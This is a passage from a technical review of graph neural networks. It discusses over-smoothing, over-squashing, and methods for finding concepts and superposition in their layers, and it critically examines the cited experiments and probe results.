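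Grohe describes two ways to remove the limit. The first is a higher-order network, which gives a state to every group of nodes, such as every triple, and can check directly whether three nodes form a triangle. This takes a lot of computation, because even six nodes make 216 ordered triples. The second is to start each node with random numbers, so that no two nodes are identical. The network can then detect when a path has returned to its start, but its output for the same graph can vary from one run to the next.

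### When the states become too similar

The theory suggests that more layers allow more complex features, yet graph networks usually work best with only a few layers. Many researchers attribute this to over-smoothing, in which the states of different nodes become more alike with depth.

Suppose a chain of three nodes has states 12, 0 and 0, and each layer replaces a node's state with the average of its own and its neighbours' states. The states become 6, 4 and 0 after one layer, and 5, 3.3 and 2 after two. The gap between the two ends halves with each layer, so it shrinks from 12 to about 0.01 after ten layers.

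Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026), in *Position*, doubt that this is what limits real networks. They compared a graph convolutional network (GCN), a common type that averages over neighbours, with networks designed to prevent over-smoothing, at depths from 2 to 64 layers. One of these, GCNII, adds part of each node's original state back in at every layer, much like a residual connection. The table shows accuracy for two graphs of scientific papers linked by citations (Cora and CiteSeer) and one of words in an encyclopedia article (Roman-Empire):

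| Dataset | Network | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 77.1% | 74.3% | 36.0% | 31.9% |
| Cora | GCNII | 76.3% | 75.3% | 75.7% | 76.3% |
| CiteSeer | GCN | 75.5% | 74.5% | 73.5% | 18.1% |
| CiteSeer | GCNII | 76.0% | 76.4% | 76.6% | 77.6% |
| Roman-Empire | GCN | 41.5% | 27.3% | 18.7% | 14.6% |
| Roman-Empire | GCNII | 56.9% | 65.1% | 61.0% | 58.0% |

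GCNII avoids the collapse, but on the citation graphs it does hardly better with 64 layers than with two. On Roman-Empire, it does clearly better with four layers than with two, then gets worse as more are added. Kormann and colleagues suggest that distant nodes mostly carry no useful information for these tasks. The GCN's accuracy on Roman-Empire fell before its node states became alike, so over-smoothing can't have caused the initial drop.

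Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025) argue in *Oversmoothing, "Oversquashing", Heterophily, Long-Range, and more* that over-smoothing is not a general property of graph networks. In their experiments, the differences between node states grew with depth in GIN. The differences shrank in several other networks, but doubling the weights made them grow instead. This only rescales the states, so it wouldn't make the nodes easier to classify. Smoothing can help if the nodes of each class converge on a separate point before they all converge on the same one. Other problems, such as vanishing gradients and overfitting, could also lower the accuracy of deep networks.

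### Too much information in one state

Over-squashing, a different problem, occurs when too much information is compressed into one node's state. The number of nodes within reach can grow exponentially with the number of layers, while each state keeps the same length. If every node has three neighbours and no two paths meet, ten layers collect information from 3,070 nodes into a single state. The network may then fail to detect a feature that depends on two distant nodes, even if it could do so in principle. Uri Alon and Eran Yahav, who introduced the idea in 2020, showed that common graph networks fail on artificial tasks that need information from distant nodes.

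Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica argue that the term "over-squashing" covers two separate problems. One is the number of messages that a node's state has to absorb, which can be large after a single layer if the node has very many neighbours. The other is a bottleneck in the graph itself, such as a single edge between two large groups of nodes. Adding edges can relieve the bottleneck, but it also increases the number of messages.

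Kormann and colleagues tested three methods that change the edges in this way and found no consistent benefit. One of them, SDRF, raised the best accuracy of a GIN from 66.5% to 72.9% on a protein dataset but lowered it from 60.6% to 50.3% on an enzyme dataset. They conclude that most real tasks depend on a small neighbourhood, or on distant nodes whose contributions the network can process separately. But they tested common benchmarks, and if few of these require combining distant information, the results can't show how well graph networks would combine it.

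### Why a graph is not an image

The car detector in InceptionV1 could favour windows at the top and wheels at the bottom because every pixel in an image has a fixed place on a grid. Graphs have no fixed coordinate system that applies across inputs (Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò, 2025, *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*). A standard message-passing layer treats all neighbours alike, so a composite feature can depend on which parts are connected but not on where they lie, unless node or edge labels encode position.

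Graph networks also have far fewer layers in which to build a hierarchy. Image networks can have hundreds of layers, while the networks in which Xuanyuan and colleagues looked for concepts had three. With three rounds of message passing, a network can nest neighbour counts at most three deep. A deeper COMBINE function can process the information from each round more thoroughly, but it can't bring in information from more distant nodes.

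The difficulty of telling a six-node ring from two triangles has no counterpart in ordinary image recognition. A convolutional network can learn to distinguish a drawing of a hexagon from a drawing of two triangles because the lines meet at different angles and lie in different places. In the graph, each node and its connections look the same in both cases, and adding layers doesn't help because it only repeats the same comparison over a longer distance.

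## What trained graph networks are found to detect

The theorems about graph networks describe what a network could detect with suitable weights. To find out what trained networks do detect, Xuanyuan and colleagues matched units to concepts, much as Network Dissection does for image networks. Graphs make one part of this easier, since nobody has to label concepts by hand when the graph itself specifies whether a node is a nitrogen atom or has three neighbours.

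The networks were trained on four collections of graphs. MUTAG contains molecules that do or don't cause mutations, PROTEINS contains proteins, and Reddit-Binary contains discussion threads. IMDB-Binary contains groups of actors who appeared in films together, which the network has to classify as romance or action. The networks had two or three message-passing layers with 64 units each.

### Matching units to formulas

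The search for a unit's concept starts from a list of base concepts. For a molecule, these describe an atom's type, the types of its neighbours, how many neighbours it has, and how many neighbours one of its neighbours has. A beam search then joins these into longer formulas with AND, OR and NOT, keeping the ten best at each step, as Mu and Andreas did for image networks.

The score for one graph is

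score = IoU × (activation on the matching nodes / total activation)

Here the IoU compares the nodes that fit the formula with the nodes where the unit's activation exceeds a threshold. Suppose a formula fits five atoms in a molecule, the unit is above its threshold on four, and three atoms are in both groups. The two groups cover six atoms in total, so the IoU is 3/6 = 0.5. If the three shared atoms have 8 of the unit's total activation of 10, the score is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Xuanyuan and colleagues average this score over all graphs and call the best formula's average the unit's interpretability. They also try several thresholds and keep the one that gives the best score, which makes good matches somewhat easier to get than in Network Dissection, where the threshold is set before looking at the concepts.

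In the MUTAG network, at least three units responded to nitro groups in slightly different ways, and others responded to carbon rings. One unit responded to almost everything outside the rings and nitro groups. The ring units typically contributed much more to the final prediction than other units did.

There is no base concept for being in a ring, so the formula for a ring unit has to describe the atoms through their neighbours. MUTAG consists of aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds, in which most carbons presumably belong to rings, so a unit that responds to any carbon with two carbon neighbours would look like a ring detector in these molecules.

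In the Reddit network, one unit responded to users with many replies and another to users more than one step away from anyone popular. A third responded to a few users who each answered many others, a known sign of a question-and-answer thread. The last pattern is nested because it depends on a node having many neighbours that each have few neighbours of their own.

The IMDB network did much less to build complex concepts from simple ones. Nearly all its active units responded to a node's number of neighbours, and many perfectly matched the formulas used to describe them. A unit for nodes with at most seven neighbours was a strong sign of the action genre, while one for nodes with at most five was a strong sign of romance. One layer is enough to count neighbours, so many units at the end of this three-layer network detected something the first layer could have detected.

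A unit that perfectly matches a concept isn't necessarily important to the classification. In the MUTAG and Reddit networks, the units that best separated the classes had middling match scores of around 0.5. Xuanyuan and colleagues considered measuring importance by silencing units, but found this unreliable because several units often detect nearly the same thing. For example, silencing one unit that detects nitro groups leaves at least two others that do.

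### Scores in ten-layer networks

Xuanyuan and colleagues trained ten-layer networks on MUTAG and Reddit-Binary and scored the units after every layer to see whether different concepts appear at different depths. The average score fell in the later layers.

This could happen in a network with a perfect hierarchy. After five layers, a unit can depend on nodes five steps away, but the base concepts only cover nodes within about two steps. Joining them with AND or OR doesn't extend that range, because every part of the formula describes the same node and its surroundings. A unit that precisely detected "a ring carbon opposite a nitro group" would therefore get a poor score.

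It could equally happen in a network with no hierarchy, where later units respond to a blurred average of everything nearby. The ten-layer networks were less accurate than the shallow ones, which Xuanyuan and colleagues attribute to over-smoothing, so some of their later units may well have been of this kind. The two cases can't be told apart from these scores, but they could be with larger base concepts, which would raise the scores of units that had learned larger structures but not of units that respond to a blurred average.

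The list contains only small patterns, which puts the highest layers at a disadvantage, whereas the labels in Network Dissection do this to the lowest layers.

The scores also fell with longer training. Two MUTAG networks, trained for 100 and 400 epochs, were equally accurate on new molecules, but the units in the 100-epoch network were much more interpretable. A lower score in a later layer is therefore not a sign that the layer has learned less.

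### Clusters of node states

Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021), in *GCExplainer*, looked for concepts in whole node states instead of single units. Their method takes the states of all nodes after a layer and uses k-means to group nearby states into k clusters. It treats each cluster as a concept. They illustrate each concept by drawing the neighbourhoods of the nodes closest to the cluster's centre.

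Clustering nodes avoids a fixed list of concepts, but people still have to name the clusters and choose how many to use. Completeness measures how accurately a decision tree can predict the correct answer from a node's cluster alone. In one task, completeness was 81% with five clusters and 96% with ten.

That task, BA-Shapes, consists of one random graph of 300 nodes with 80 "houses" attached, each a square with a triangle on top. The network must classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as part of the random graph. In BA-Grid the attached shapes are three-by-three grids of nodes, and in Tree-Cycles they are six-node rings attached to a tree. Magister and colleagues clustered every layer's states, so their study is one of the few direct comparisons between layers of ordinary graph networks.

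| Completeness | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 61.2% | 75.2% | 96.4% | 96.4% | – |
| BA-Grid | 81.0% | 83.4% | 98.5% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Tree-Cycles | 84.1% | 80.7% | 94.9% | 93.8% | – |
| Reddit-Binary (message-passing layers only) | 92.4% | 96.9% | 94.9% | 95.2% | – |

The rise in BA-Shapes makes sense given what each layer can detect. All nodes start out identical, so a layer that adds up the neighbours' states can at first only count them. Ignoring the link to the random graph, the top of a house has two neighbours, and so does each bottom node, while a middle node has three. The top and bottom become distinguishable only one layer later, because both neighbours of the top have three neighbours themselves, whereas a bottom node is next to another bottom node. (A GCN can use some of this information one layer earlier, because it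 scales each message by the number of neighbours at both ends.)

This is good evidence that the later states reflect nested neighbour counts, as we would expect if the layers build on one another. But the task requires such counts, and completeness measures only how well the clusters predict the answer. In Reddit-Binary the first layer did almost as well as the later ones, probably because the number of replies to each user is informative by itself.

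A finer test showed a less regular pattern. Magister and colleagues listed eight roles that a node in a house can have, such as a bottom node on the side away from the link to the random graph. They clustered the states from each of five successive layers and found three, two, four, five and three of these roles, respectively.

### Merging groups of nodes

Clusters from a single layer don't show how one concept becomes part of another. Jürß and colleagues therefore designed a network, HELP, that makes the parts explicit:

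1. Run several message-passing layers.
2. Sort the node states from a batch of graphs into clusters.
3. Merge connected nodes that fall into the same cluster. The new node's state is the average of theirs.
4. Repeat the process on the smaller graph, then pool the remaining nodes to make a prediction.

In a molecule, the three atoms of a nitro group might become one node, which the next step could treat as a single part. Two nitro groups in different places would become separate nodes, because only connected nodes merge.

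To measure how consistent a concept is, Jürß and colleagues count how often each shape appears among the groups of nodes assigned to it. A shape counts as noise if it makes up less than 10% of them. Conformity is the share that remains:

conformity = Σ oⱼ / o, summed over the shapes with oⱼ ≥ 0.1 · o

Here o is the number of groups assigned to the concept and oⱼ is the number with shape j. If a concept contains 60 nitro groups, 25 hydroxyl groups and 15 shapes that occur once each, its conformity is 85%. A concept can therefore score high even if it includes several common shapes, which makes sense if the differences between them don't affect the answer.

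They compared HELP with GCExplainer, applied to the last layer of an ordinary GCN. The tasks included predicting whether a molecule causes mutations (Mutagenicity) and whether it can pass from the blood into the brain (BBBP). To measure completeness, they predicted each molecule's class from all the concepts it contained. They also measured the completeness of the atoms' input features alone, without information about bonds.

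| Task | Concepts from | Network's accuracy | Completeness | Conformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | HELP, first merging step | 77.0% | 73.7% | 83.6% |
| Mutagenicity | GCExplainer | 80.5% | 77.5% | 16.5% |
| Mutagenicity | input features alone | – | 62.1% | – |
| BBBP | HELP, first merging step | 85.0% | 80.8% | 84.8% |
| BBBP | GCExplainer | 84.9% | 86.0% | 5.8% |
| BBBP | input features alone | – | 79.4% | – |

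HELP's concepts were far more consistent than GCExplainer's but predicted the answer slightly less well. Much of the gap in conformity is probably because HELP counts only the atoms it merged as part of a concept, while GCExplainer counts a node's whole neighbourhood. Two nitro groups attached to different molecules therefore count as the same shape under HELP but as different shapes under GCExplainer.

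For BBBP, in the last row, HELP's concepts were only 1.4 percentage points more complete than the input features. A high completeness score can thus come from a task that needs hardly any composite features, so it means little unless compared with the score for the input features alone.

Jürß and colleagues also built an artificial task in which small shapes such as triangles make up a larger shape. After the first merging step, HELP had a concept for the centre of a house. Some later concepts were more specific, separating the centres of houses with two connections from those with three, while others were more general, such as one for at least two neighbouring houses of any kind. Later concepts were therefore built from earlier ones, but they were not always more abstract or more specialised. One concept covered both the centre of a house and the body of a pentagon, which look unrelated,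 although the concepts together still predicted every answer.

HELP is designed to merge nodes whatever the task, so its hierarchy isn't evidence that ordinary networks work this way. Even with this restriction, it does about as well as an ordinary network on BBBP, though slightly worse on Mutagenicity.

HELP clearly works differently from an ordinary network when classifying a graph as one circle or two. It was right every time, while a GCN was right 53.5% of the time. Ordinary message passing can't distinguish one circle from two when all nodes start out identical. HELP puts every node into the same cluster and merges each circle into a single node, so it only has to count the remaining nodes.

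### A concept after every layer

Magister and Liò (2026), in *Concept Graph Convolutions*, changed the message-passing layer. Each node has a concept vector, a second list of numbers alongside its usual state. A function at the end of every layer pushes the entries of this vector towards 0 or 1, and rounding them gives the node's current concept. In the standard version, nodes exchange a mixture of states and concept vectors. In the "pure" version, they exchange only concept vectors, so everything a layer passes on is part of a concept.

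In the STARS task, a network must determine how many star shapes are attached to a random graph. In a pure network with two layers, a first-layer concept marked nodes with exactly two neighbours, and a second-layer concept marked nodes attached to the same two stars. Some nodes belonged to both concepts. This is a simple, clear case of a nested feature, because the network first counts a node's neighbours and then uses how many neighbours each of them has.

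However, all three pictures of the second-layer concept came from the same graph, and Magister and Liò describe the concept as rare. Message passing also can't distinguish two nodes attached to the same stars from two nodes attached to different stars with identical surroundings, so that part of the description comes from the graph in which the concept appeared.

In the three-layer network for Mutagenicity, a concept for nitro groups appeared in the second layer but not in the third, so inspecting only the last layer would have missed it. Magister and Liò suggest that the third layer's larger neighbourhood obscures such a small group. Without a residual connection, the third layer has no separate copy of the second layer's states, so a network can lose a simple concept when it adds more information to it.

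Across the artificial node-classification tasks, completeness rose with each layer. It did not improve on Mutagenicity or Reddit-Binary, where it fell slightly. GCExplainer's results for ordinary networks are similar. Completeness rises with depth when the researchers have built a nested shape into the task, and stays roughly flat for Reddit threads.

Even on the artificial tasks, adding layers helped only up to a point. On BA-Shapes, accuracy peaked at five layers and completeness at three, and both fell beyond five.

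The new layers also don't fully show how one concept leads to another. Magister and Liò trace a second-layer concept for the bottom of a house to its three neighbours, which the network gave attention scores of 0.48, 0.34 and 0.18. The two higher scores plausibly went to the nodes inside the house, but the scores can't explain much of the result, because all three neighbours had the same first-layer concept and attention made up only a tenth of the weighting. The new concept must depend on the pattern of connections or on differences that disappear when the vectors are rounded.

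### Cycles that share a direction

Pertl and colleagues studied superposition in ordinary graph networks with a task in which the parts are cycles, which are closed rings of nodes. For each graph, the network has to say whether it contains both a triangle and a hexagon and, separately, whether it contains both a square and a pentagon. The only input is each node's number of neighbours. A network could solve this by detecting the four cycles separately and then combining the results in pairs.

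They trained three network designs, GCN, GIN and GAT (which learns how strongly to weight each neighbour), 250 times each with different starting weights. Every network had three layers of 16 units. For each kind of cycle, they trained a linear probe on the output of the last message-passing layer to predict whether a node belonged to such a cycle. The probe's weights give a direction for that cycle. They measured the cosine of the angle between directions, which is 1 if they point the same way, −1 if they point opposite ways and 0 if they are perpendicular.

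The table shows the share of networks in which the directions for at least one pair of cycles had a cosine above 0.9 in absolute value, meaning that they were within about 26 degrees of pointing the same way or opposite ways. Pooling here either averages the nodes' states or takes each unit's maximum across the nodes.

| Network | Pooling | Before pooling (nodes) | After pooling (whole graph) |
|---|---|---|---|
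| GCN | average | 87.8% | 44.9% |
| GCN | maximum | 78.8% | 20.2% |
| GIN | average | 44.4% | 1.1% |
| GIN | maximum | 41.2% | 9.2% |
| GAT | average | 64.1% | 10.0% |
| GAT | maximum | 63.0% | 12.2% |

The networks had 16 units for four kinds of cycle, more than enough to give each its own direction, so a shortage of units doesn't explain the superposition here. Triangles usually shared a direction with squares, and pentagons with hexagons. In 15% of the GCNs with average pooling, all four directions were nearly parallel, as if the network had one feature for "cycle". Some networks with overlapping directions still had perfect test accuracy.

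After pooling, the directions fitted the task better. In the GIN with average pooling, the directions for triangles and hexagons became similar, and these two cycles belong to the same question. The directions for squares and pentagons pointed in opposite ways. Pertl and colleagues suggest that this helps the network reject graphs with only one of the two cycles it needs. Some of the similarity may come from the data, because half of the graphs contain both a triangle and a hexagon, whereas 39% would if the two occurred independently.

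So the network combines the parts largely at the end, where pooling and the final layer separate what message passing has left mixed. This is composition in the looser sense, since the answer depends on which cycles are present and not on how they are arranged. The overlap also makes the network's features harder to trace, because a node-level direction for "triangle" might respond almost as strongly to squares.

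### How can these networks detect a cycle?

Pertl and colleagues explain the overlap between similar cycles by closed walks, which are routes that start and end at the same node. Detectors for squares and triangles would rely on many of the same short walks. This doesn't explain how the network detects a cycle in the first place, because message passing can't, in principle, recognise that a path has returned to its start. Each layer adds up everything that arrives at a node, without distinguishing walks that started there from walks that started elsewhere.

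The way the graphs were made suggests an easier method. Each cycle is connected to the rest of the graph at a single node, which has at least three neighbours. All its other nodes have exactly two. A triangle therefore has two such nodes in a row, a square three, a pentagon four and a hexagon five. The paths between cycles contain at most one.

A network can therefore recognise each cycle by the length of a chain, without detecting that both ends are the same node. Three layers are enough, because the farthest node in a hexagon is three steps from the connecting node. Chains of similar length would also produce similar activations, which could explain why triangles and squares share a direction. The probes can't show whether the trained networks use this method, but it could let them succeed at the task without overcoming the theoretical limit.

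Pelletreau-Duris, van Bakel and Cochez (2024), in *Do Graph Neural Network States Contain Graph Properties?*, report another apparent case of cycle detection. Each graph has a random part with a grid, a house or both attached, and the network has to identify the graphs with both. A grid contains four squares and a house contains one, so a graph with both has five. The researchers trained linear probes on each layer of GCN, GIN and GAT networks to predict various graph properties, and scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in a property that a probe explains. The number of squares consistently had the highest score, which they take as confirmation that the networks rely on it.

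Counting edges would work almost as well as counting squares. The random part of each graph contains no squares, which suggests that it is a tree. If one edge joins each shape to the tree, the number of edges minus the number of nodes is 1 for a graph with a house, 3 with a grid and 5 with both. This difference is enough to solve the task. If half the graphs contain both shapes and the rest are split evenly between houses and grids, it also predicts the number of squares with an R² of 0.93. The network can compute the difference by adding up every node's number of neighbours, which takes one layer.

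The probe could even succeed by reading only the network's answer. Under the same assumptions, a layer that contained only the correct answer would give an R² of 0.58 for the number of squares. That may be why the networks' accuracy and their highest probe scores had a correlation of 0.992.

Networks also do badly on a harder version of this task. Magister and Liò used graphs averaging about 123 nodes. A GCN reached 63% accuracy and the layers they proposed reached about 55%, where guessing gives 50%. If graph networks readily learned to recognise grids and houses by their squares, a larger random part should not have made the task so difficult.

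### Layer-by-layer probes

Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues found that early layers already predicted some properties of the whole graph, a result they could not explain. They had expected those properties to appear in later layers, and early layers to contain local properties, such as a node's number of neighbours. The average distance between nodes was readable in early layers and then gradually faded.

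The design of the probe offers a partial explanation. The probe receives the concatenated states of all the nodes, so it can add up information from the entire graph even if each state describes only a node's immediate neighbours. It can then read a global property from the first layer, although no single node contains it. To test whether the network itself has combined the information, a researcher would have to probe one node at a time.

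Probes were also applied to a GIN trained on the ClinTox dataset to predict whether drugs are toxic. After pooling, the best-predicted property was the average number of neighbours per atom, with an R² of 0.81. Its R² was 0.80 and 0.75 in the next two layers, and the probe failed to converge in the last. The R² for the spectral radius, a measure of how strongly connected the molecule is, fell from 0.74 after pooling to 0.07 in the last layer.

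Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues see a link with chemistry, since the number of bonds an atom forms affects how it reacts. But in a connected molecule, the average number of neighbours depends only on the number of atoms and rings. A network could preserve it without having learned anything about toxicity, and an untrained one might too. The decline towards the output shows that the last layers discard this information. Because these scores were all measured after pooling, they give little evidence of whether message passing built more complex features earlier.

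*Probing Graph Representations* (2023) describes a more targeted design for molecules, in which a probe can test, for example, whether the output of a network's second layer shows that a molecule contains an aromatic ring. Software can compute many such properties for any molecule, so researchers can make large test sets without labelling them by hand. The design would suit a comparison between layers well, because researchers could choose properties that need one, two or three rounds of message passing and check whether each can be detected at the first layer where that is possible.

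### Evidence from ordinary networks

HELP and the concept graph convolution are both designed to produce concepts, so their clearest examples of composition are weak evidence about standard networks. Even the GCN that Magister and Liò used for comparison had an extra step after its message-passing layers that pushed the node states towards distinct concepts.

For ordinary networks, the only comparisons across message-passing layers are the formula scores in ten-layer networks, the completeness of GCExplainer's clusters and the probes for graph properties. The clusters fit the layered account best, but mainly on artificial tasks that require nested neighbour counts. All three measure what a layer contains, but they don't test whether a particular later feature depends on a particular earlier one, which Rajaram and colleagues tested in InceptionV1 by cutting connections.

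Such a test should be easier in a graph network than in an image network, because there are only a few layers and the possible parts are known. In a network trained on MUTAG, a researcher could find the first-layer units that respond to a nitrogen bonded to two oxygens, silence them all at once, and check whether later units still respond to the carbon attached to the nitro group. Silencing them one at a time would not be enough, because many units detect nearly the same thing.
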